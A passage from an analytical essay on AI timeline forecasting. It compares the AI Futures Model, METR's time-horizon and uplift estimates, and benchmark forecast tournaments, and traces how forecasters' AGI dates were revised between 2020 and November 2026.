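Lifland's answer is reasonable, and the revised model no longer treats an AI with a 15-second time horizon like one with a 15-minute horizon. But the new schedule of probabilities is also a judgement. The critic was right that the forecast date depends heavily on a belief about future growth that the available data could not settle.

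### The AI Futures Model and its revisions

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this with a larger model. Its first milestone is the "automated coder", an AI that can take over all of a leading company's coding. The model still extends METR's trend to the horizon an automated coder would need, but only to estimate how much effective compute reaching that horizon would take. Other equations calculate how fast effective compute grows, based on human programmers, AI programmers, computing power for experiments and "research taste" (skill at choosing which experiments to run).

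The shape of the curve still matters a lot. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, reported that replacing his superexponential trend with a constant one moved the arrival of the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. With a faster doubling time of about four months, the constant trend gave 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing the curve's shape could move the date from 2028 to 2049. The effect probably varies because it depends on the other inputs. In the table above, for example, shape matters more when the required horizon is longer.

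AI Futures Project first revised the inputs in April 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months, and Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one. His median moved more than a year earlier.

By August the modellers had become dissatisfied with time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite one did. They added two other ways to set the requirement. One was based on AI companies' revenue, and the other, which they preferred, was based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the companies' programmers.

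They also published a version with only three inputs, which assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one input at a time, using other values from the same update.

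| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months to automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift needed is 32, as in the full model | 25 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 |
| Current uplift is 4 | 13 |
| Current uplift is 1.2 | 33 |
| Current uplift is 1.04 | 44 |

The required level is now much less of a problem, as the modellers intended, and the largest uncertainty is the current uplift from AI. An uplift of 4 was the average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. The values of 1.04 and 1.2 come from a METR study that probably underestimated the uplift, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Population forecasters had a similar problem when they misjudged current fertility, but forecasters can reduce this kind of error now by measuring current conditions better.

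Kokotajlo was struck that estimates based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but one person chose the inputs for all three. A note in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the modellers may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple model's results before setting his uplift inputs.

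In the November revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) again moved their dates for fully automated AI research earlier because of a single estimate of the current rate of progress. The estimate came from METR, which judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

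How far such an estimate should move a forecast depends on whether the acceleration compounds, with faster research producing AI that speeds up research still more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if it does, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If progress instead stayed at twice the old rate, the remaining time would only halve, so a gap that would have taken six years to close would take three. Measuring the current speed of progress can't determine which assumption is right, just as measuring time horizons couldn't determine the shape of their growth.

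### Inputs compared with added detail

METR's simpler model is the nearest thing to a direct test of whether detail matters. Its author, Thomas Kwa, wrote it in about 15 hours as an alternative to the AI Futures Model. It has 8 parameters instead of 33, and omits time horizons and research taste. The share of AI research that AI can automate, f, follows an S-shaped curve:

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v × ln(E / E₅₀)))

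Here E is effective compute, E₅₀ is the level of E at which AI automates half of the work, and v is how quickly automation responds to more capable AI. As f rises, the remaining human work goes faster, so software improves faster and E grows more quickly.

The simpler model's median date for 99% automation is 2032. Kwa concluded that the larger model's results were fairly robust to simplification, although the two models define their milestones differently. Removing 25 parameters changed the broad conclusion very little, but changing the shape of the larger model's time-horizon curve could move its date by 21 years.

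The simple model's dates were most sensitive to v and to how quickly software improvements become harder to find. Kwa put 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. By the formula, effective compute must then grow by 3 to 8.4 powers of ten to go from 50% to 99% automation. He assumed that computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year, or 1.1 powers of ten. If that pace held, going from 50% to 99% would take from under three years to seven and a half years.

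The AI Futures Project's switch from its old model to its new one is evidence against this claim. With Lifland's middle inputs, the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the change roughly as follows.

| Reason for the later date | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of inputs, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
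| Slower assumed growth in computing and staff | 1 year |
| Smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone | 2 years |
| Treating computing for experiments as a separate need | 1 year |

Only the first two rows are ordinary changes of input. The other three years came from rewriting the equations, so method mattered here. Part of the effect came from a programming error. The modellers meant to estimate how much AI would speed up research halfway to the milestone by subtracting 1 from the starting and final speed-ups and then interpolating between them. The code left out the subtraction, so with a starting speed-up of 1.1 and a final one of 8.5, it gave 3.06 at the halfway point instead of 1.87. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the error moved the more complex model's median by about nine months.

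Much of the rest came from an assumption built into the old equations, that software would stay just as easy to improve however much researchers had already improved it. The modellers wrote that they had not realised they were assuming this. World 3's equations also had hidden assumptions. Method caused most of the change in the AI forecast if only inputs count as assumptions, but assumptions probably mattered more if beliefs built into the equations count too.

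The models also share inputs, which makes their agreement less informative. Davidson and Epoch AI both set their computing requirements by Cotra's method, and Epoch AI took its estimate of the returns to hardware research from Davidson. Kwa describes his ranges as educated guesses based on other timeline models and on asking around. His projection of computing power after 2030 approximates the AI Futures Project's. This borrowing can lead to assumption drag. In 2025, GATE used a requirement estimated in 2020. That would be drag if better evidence had contradicted the estimate, but not merely because the estimate was old. The AI Futures Project thinks that trends in AI's measured performance are now better evidence than comparisons with the brain.

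### The case for explicit models

The modellers accept that their results depend on judgement. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* states that only some of its inputs have an empirical basis and that the rest are intuitive guesses. It argues that forecasters without a model make similar guesses but keep them private. Building a model requires writing them down, shows which ones matter and lets other people replace them. Davidson's model, GATE and the AI Futures Model all have websites where anyone can change the assumptions. A commenter on Davidson's report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, urged readers to set the five or ten most important variables to the values they believed.

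This defence has worked in practice. Because FutureSearch entered its own inputs, readers can see that it disagreed with Lifland mainly about feedback, code complexity and unknown obstacles, and not about METR's trend. Readers could not have learned this if two experts had only announced 2028 and 2032. Forecasters have also used the models to decide what to measure next. The AI Futures Project turned to uplift after finding that its dates depended too much on how it interpreted time horizons.

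It supports using models as tools for argument, but doesn't show that their dates are accurate. Kwa wanted to test his model on data from before 2026, but thought this was probably impossible because the model mainly describes AI automating research, and AI had automated very little research before 2025. A reader who sees only the median date also learns nothing about the inputs. Users tend to remember the number and forget the conditions it depends on, as Keyfitz found with population projections.

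Adjustable inputs also reveal only the assumptions that the modellers knew they were making. The first AI 2027 forecast left out the difficulty of improving software and had no slider for it, so readers could not correct the omission by changing the inputs. Lifland fixed it in May 2025 after suggestions from an outside reader, Peter Johnson. The correction pushed the simpler model's median back by 13 months, more than all his other changes that month combined. The modellers had published their code with the forecast, which lets outsiders examine the equations as well as the inputs.

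## How AI forecasts have fared and been revised

Many shorter-range forecasts about AI can already be checked, unlike the dates in AI timeline models. Most concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that developers use to compare AI systems. Someone forecasting a benchmark score must decide, much as a timeline modeller does, whether to extend the recent trend or expect it to slow down.

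### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned the platform Hypermind to forecast AI performance on four benchmarks, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. The other two test video recognition and the recognition of images altered to fool image-recognition systems.

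A year later, AI scored 50.3% on MATH. Steinhardt wrote in *AI forecasting two years in* that the forecasters had done poorly and that actual performance fell in the far upper tail of their predicted ranges. Hypermind's software may have contributed to the poor results, because it limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express. One forecaster, commenting on *AI forecasting one year in*, thought a wider range might have covered the MMLU result but very likely not the MATH result.

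According to another comment, the only MATH results available to the forecasters came from the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, without chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Extrapolating from those scores meant assuming that nobody would soon find a much better way to use the models. That assumption was wrong, but the forecasters had no results that contradicted it.

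Forecasters had such a result by the summer of 2022. Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following year. His forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, were the most accurate and also well calibrated, so at least some forecasters dropped the old assumption within a year.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people forecast, held a larger tournament between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts in the relevant fields and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on short-range questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The table uses figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* and shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

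| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A single result like these would prove little, since an event with a 10% chance happens one time in ten. The four results are also not independent evidence, because the same improvements in language models contributed to all of them. But the MATH result of mid-2022 had already shown how fast scores could rise, so anyone who still expected slow progress that October was relying on an assumption that new data had just undermined. This is plausibly assumption drag, though it lasted a few months rather than the decade or more seen in American driving forecasts.

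The participants were too optimistic about some technologies, so they were not cautious about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Participants also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. Across all 38 questions, individual participants were no more accurate than a rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that did not happen.

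### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters were much more accurate on benchmarks in AI Digest's survey for 2025, which had 421 participants, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Quantity | Latest value in the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
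| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The horizon was only a year, which makes good forecasts easier. Most respondents also followed AI closely. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, but they forecast no better than those who expected this later. Respondents missed by a large margin on Cybench, partly because many thought developers would be reluctant to report high scores on a test of hacking skill.

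The revenue forecast started from the survey's outdated figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the true figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4. Applying that factor to the correct starting figure gives $21.8 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for about 40% of the shortfall. The other 60% came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew by a factor of 4.8. Epoch AI similarly concludes that a current starting figure would have improved the forecast but not fixed it.

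The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, in one round, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

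Forecasts about mathematics were further off. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Todd himself had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had suspected a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

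That suspicion was reasonable in 2024, when there was little evidence about whether the gap existed. In August 2025, Todd forecast that the top FrontierMath score would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. By the end of 2025 he had switched to the new trend, and his forecasts improved. In the updating rule, his initial approach corresponds to a k of about 50%, which would have been a good choice if progress had slowed again.

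On most measures, progress was slower than the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the forecast quantities were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% in July 2026, after more data came in. Their first estimate would have been 75% if they had averaged the predictions individually instead of grouping them by category, so the averaging method mattered as much as the new data.

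*AI 2027* assumed that AI sped up programmers in early 2025 more than it did. AI Futures Project (2026) explains that a METR study which found AI slowing programmers down had not yet come out, so the assumption was wrong but not outdated at the time. The scenario also underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would bring in $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's figure at about $65 billion.

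### The trend in task length

METR's time horizon provides a direct check on an input to timeline models. The table takes the first *AI 2027* model's starting point of 15 minutes in March 2025, projects it forward under different assumptions, and compares the results, in minutes, with two measurements. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports both measurements, the second of which is for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

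| Assumption | 20 April 2026 (13 months) | 8 May 2026 (14 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 54 | 60 |
| First doubling in 4.5 months, each later one 10% slower | 95 | 108 |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 111 | 130 |
| First doubling in 4.5 months, each later one 10% faster | 141 | 174 |
| METR's measurement | 90 | 186 |

The seven-month doubling time for METR's whole record up to early 2025 was clearly too long, but 14 months of data could not settle the shape of the curve. In April the slowing curve fitted best. Less than three weeks later, after METR had tested one more model, the accelerating curve fitted best, and the average doubling time since March 2025 had fallen from five months to under four. In the previous section's example, changing the assumed shape of the curve moved the forecasting model's date by eleven years.

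The expert panel answered its questions about the time horizon when the best score was still 1.5 hours, and its median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. That growth in just over eight months implies a doubling every seven months, which was the old rate. Measurements since 2024 had pointed to a doubling about every four months, which would have given over six hours. Before the survey had closed, METR's May result of 3.1 hours was already close to the panel's year-end forecast.

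This is one of the clearer signs of assumption drag in the AI record, because the newer rate was public when the experts answered. They may not have extrapolated at all, and the match with seven months could be a coincidence. But their longer-range forecast implied even slower progress. They gave an even chance that AI would manage eight-hour tasks by 2030, while the superforecasters said 2028. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours takes only 1.2 doublings, so the experts expected each doubling to take at least two years.

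### What went wrong with biological anchors

There are now six years of data to check the inputs of Cotra's 2020 model against. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on an analysis by John Crox, who compared the growth rates in Cotra's and Davidson's models with Epoch AI's measurements. The rates for spending and the price of computing were close. But Cotra and Davidson had expected software efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, and it improved by about 200%, which means it roughly tripled each year. Because of this and smaller errors, including the omission of longer training runs, they projected that effective compute would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, when it actually grew by a factor of 10.7.

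Suppose the gap in 2020 was twelve orders of magnitude, Astral Codex Ten's rough figure. It would close in about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and in about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting software efficiency alone gives 13 years, so that one wrong input accounts for nearly all of the difference. Crox corrected the inputs to Davidson's model in this way and got 2030. This comes close to rerunning a model with the inputs that came true, but nobody yet knows whether the 2030 date is right.

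Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on software efficiency than on any other main input. She relied mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown of image-recognition systems, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate because developers can optimise directly for a narrow test, whereas nobody had yet trained the kind of system she was forecasting. Using the study's rate unchanged would have removed about 30% of the error in this input (measured in powers of ten). The rest of the error arose because matching the old system had become an easy task with few gains left, while efficiency improves much faster at the frontier.

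Cotra's 2020 assumption about how fast software would improve proved too slow, but there was little data to base it on. The same assumption is harder to defend in later work. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, used two more years of data to argue that software would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. Yet in Davidson's 2023 model, effective compute still grew too slowly because the model assumed slow software progress.

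Cotra's critics mostly attacked the anchors, such as the estimate that evolution required 10^45 operations. These hardly affected the date, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out. The blogger Nostalgebraist came closest to the real weakness, arguing that an elaborate model could depend on one or two parameters, but mentioned the software forecast almost as an aside. Hobbhahn pointed out that the model understated the uncertainty because it used single values for inputs such as the software forecast. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

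Yudkowsky objected that a new approach to AI would make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten argues that this has not happened, since progress has mostly come from more computing power and steady gains in efficiency. But Yudkowsky also argued that AI would arrive before Cotra's date, and the evidence so far supports that.

### How the dates moved

In 2022, Cotra shortened her own median to 2040. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* has the longest detailed record of revisions, covering forecasts by Kokotajlo and Lifland. The table gives their median dates for AGI (artificial general intelligence), by which they mean AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The other forecasters use somewhat different milestones.

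| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | | |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | | |
| Late 2020 | 2030 | | Cotra: 2050 |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 | Cotra: 2040 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | |
| Turn of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 | |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | |
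| Spring 2026 | | | Expert panel: 2050; its superforecasters: 2047 |
| November 2026 | near 2028 | near 2028 | Sentinel: about 2028, previously 2031 |

Kokotajlo's first two dates are guesses based on the probability he gave for 2040. The last row for him and Lifland, also approximate, comes from the November update, in which Lifland and colleagues each put the chance of such AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The revision by Sentinel, a forecasting group, comes from *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026).

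The panel's forecast is also later than its 2050 median suggests, because that date assumes most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts gave that an 80% chance. A 50% chance overall therefore corresponds to 62.5% in the conditional forecast, halfway between the 2050 median and the 75% point at 2065, so the unconditional median is roughly 2057. For the harder milestone of automating all human jobs, a comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites an expert survey with a median of 2116.

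Forecasters who use all the evidence they have should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Lifland moved his date earlier five times between 2021 and April 2025, later twice in 2025, and earlier three times in 2026. If each of these ten moves had been equally likely to go either way, there would be two or fewer changes of direction about 9% of the time. This is only weak evidence of slow updating, because a forecaster who reports one change of mind in two stages produces the same pattern, and the 2026 updates partly concern other milestones.

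Lifland's explanations for the first series of revisions support the idea of assumption drag, because they show that he gave up his prior assumption gradually, over four years. In 2021 he discounted early dates because he thought people drawn to AI safety were biased towards them. In 2022 he wrote that he had "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU", and he made later revisions after further results that were better than he expected.

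Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their dates in 2025 for different reasons. Lifland and Jurkovic's analysis of the gaps between benchmarks and real work persuaded Kokotajlo, who thought a slowdown in one kind of training had also influenced him. Lifland moved his date later after correcting errors in the timelines model and reading METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down, and did so again after seeing early results from the new model.

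These dates also move later as time passes, even without any news. If a forecaster thinks AGI has a 7% chance of arriving in any given year, the median is always about ten years away, and each year without AGI pushes it a year later. Kokotajlo's median moved about three and a half years later during 2025, so the passage of time can explain only part of the change.

The forecasts then moved earlier again. In April 2026 AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. After the November update, Kokotajlo's date for AGI was close to where it had been nearly two years earlier, at the start of 2025. The later dates given in 2025 may therefore have been an over-reaction to a few noisy results, as with the Danish traffic forecasters, but both revisions may also have been sensible responses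 to changing evidence.

### The November 2026 revision

METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for the report that prompted the November revision, according to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR found that a combined score across many tests had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since, 1.9 times as fast. The 95% interval for that ratio was 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of estimating the tests' difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

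METR guesses that AI's share is 80%, and applying that to the 0.9 above the old pace gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues use this figure for how much AI itself has sped up progress, and calculate that it is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario had looked too fast in February, but on this measure it now looked too slow.

Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the modellers' own model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. When a result is that unexpected, the model may be wrong, the measurement may be wrong, or both. If someone trusted the 4% and thought METR's report five times as likely under a true speed-up of that size as otherwise, the updated chance would be only 17%. If they thought the report twenty times as likely, it would be 45%. The modellers had good reason to distrust their 4%,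 but one of their new methods treats METR's uncertain estimates as known facts by keeping only the runs of the old model that match them. This method gives a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI than on the world's best human researchers.

Several simpler methods gave later dates. Extending the recent pace without further acceleration put the milestone before the end of 2027, and extending the AI speed-up that staff report put it in mid-2028. All the authors concluded that it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. In August even Kokotajlo had put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

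The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the change was overdue. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he described many of that month's revisions as "people fixing their failure to update previously", because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been reporting rapid internal progress. He also worried that some people were now over-reacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. Both criticisms could be right, since someone could ignore a company's own statements for months and then give too much weight to one outside report.

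Outsiders can't fully check the report either, because the public version leaves out the evidence for METR's judgement that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. If that judgement is wrong, the speed-up could fade when spending on computing stops accelerating, and the extrapolations to 2027 would then be wrong too.

### What benchmarks leave out

Some sceptics accept the forecasts of benchmark scores but doubt that the scores reveal much about how useful AI is at work. Epoch AI describes this as a central disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is several decades away. Tests such as RE-Bench give quick, clear feedback on small, separate tasks, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and several projects at once. On this view, the core assumption at risk is that scores reflect usefulness,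 and an accurate forecast of scores does not test that assumption.

The economic evidence so far partly supports them. Todd found that by October 2026 AI had not had large effects on employment or GDP, as he and most other forecasters had expected. AI assisted 5.7% of work at the end of 2025, which was more than the 4% most of the panel had forecast but still a small share. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel summed up this position by saying that models were becoming impressive as quickly as people with short timelines had predicted, but useful only as quickly as people with long timelines had. By November 2026, however, Patel himself expected superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz.

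Revenue is harder for the sceptics to explain. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. That is only about 0.1% of world output, so revenue can grow very fast without visibly affecting GDP. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of usefulness, since customers may be paying to experiment.

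High scores on the FrontierMath benchmark led to mathematical discoveries within two years, contrary to the sceptical assumption. That assumption was reasonable, because FrontierMath's problems have known answers. Mathematics may be a favourable case, because a computer can check a proof, and nothing comparable exists for checking a business strategy or a new drug.

### How few independent tests there are

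Hundreds of forecasts have been scored since 2021, but nearly all concern the same technology, a handful of companies and the same few years. If language models had stalled in 2023, most of the underestimates described here would have been overestimates. The forecasts may therefore provide only two or three separate tests of whether forecasters as a group adapt too slowly to AI progress: the rise in scores in 2022, the faster trend from 2024 and the acceleration METR reported in 2026.

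Lists of hits and misses don't solve the problem, because the results depend on whose forecasts the compiler picks. The State of AI Report, an annual review, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 of its own year-ahead forecasts. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous site AI Forecast Ledger, tracks the most prominent public predictions and finds that one of the five settled so far came true, the forecast that AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad. The other four predicted advances too early, including Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would replace radiologists and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

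Accuracy on short-range questions is not much of a guide to accuracy on long-range ones either. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. A forecaster who was right about the MATH benchmark has shown they can extend a trend for two or three years, which may not help them judge whether or when AI research will run without people.

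Over a longer period, forecasters made the opposite error, expecting progress too soon. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, who wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a person can do. In 1970 his colleague Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The archive collects only failures, so it can't show how common such optimism was. But forecasters who remembered those failures had reasonable grounds in 2021 to doubt that progress would be fast, much as Korean budget officials had reasonable grounds to assume that births would not recover.
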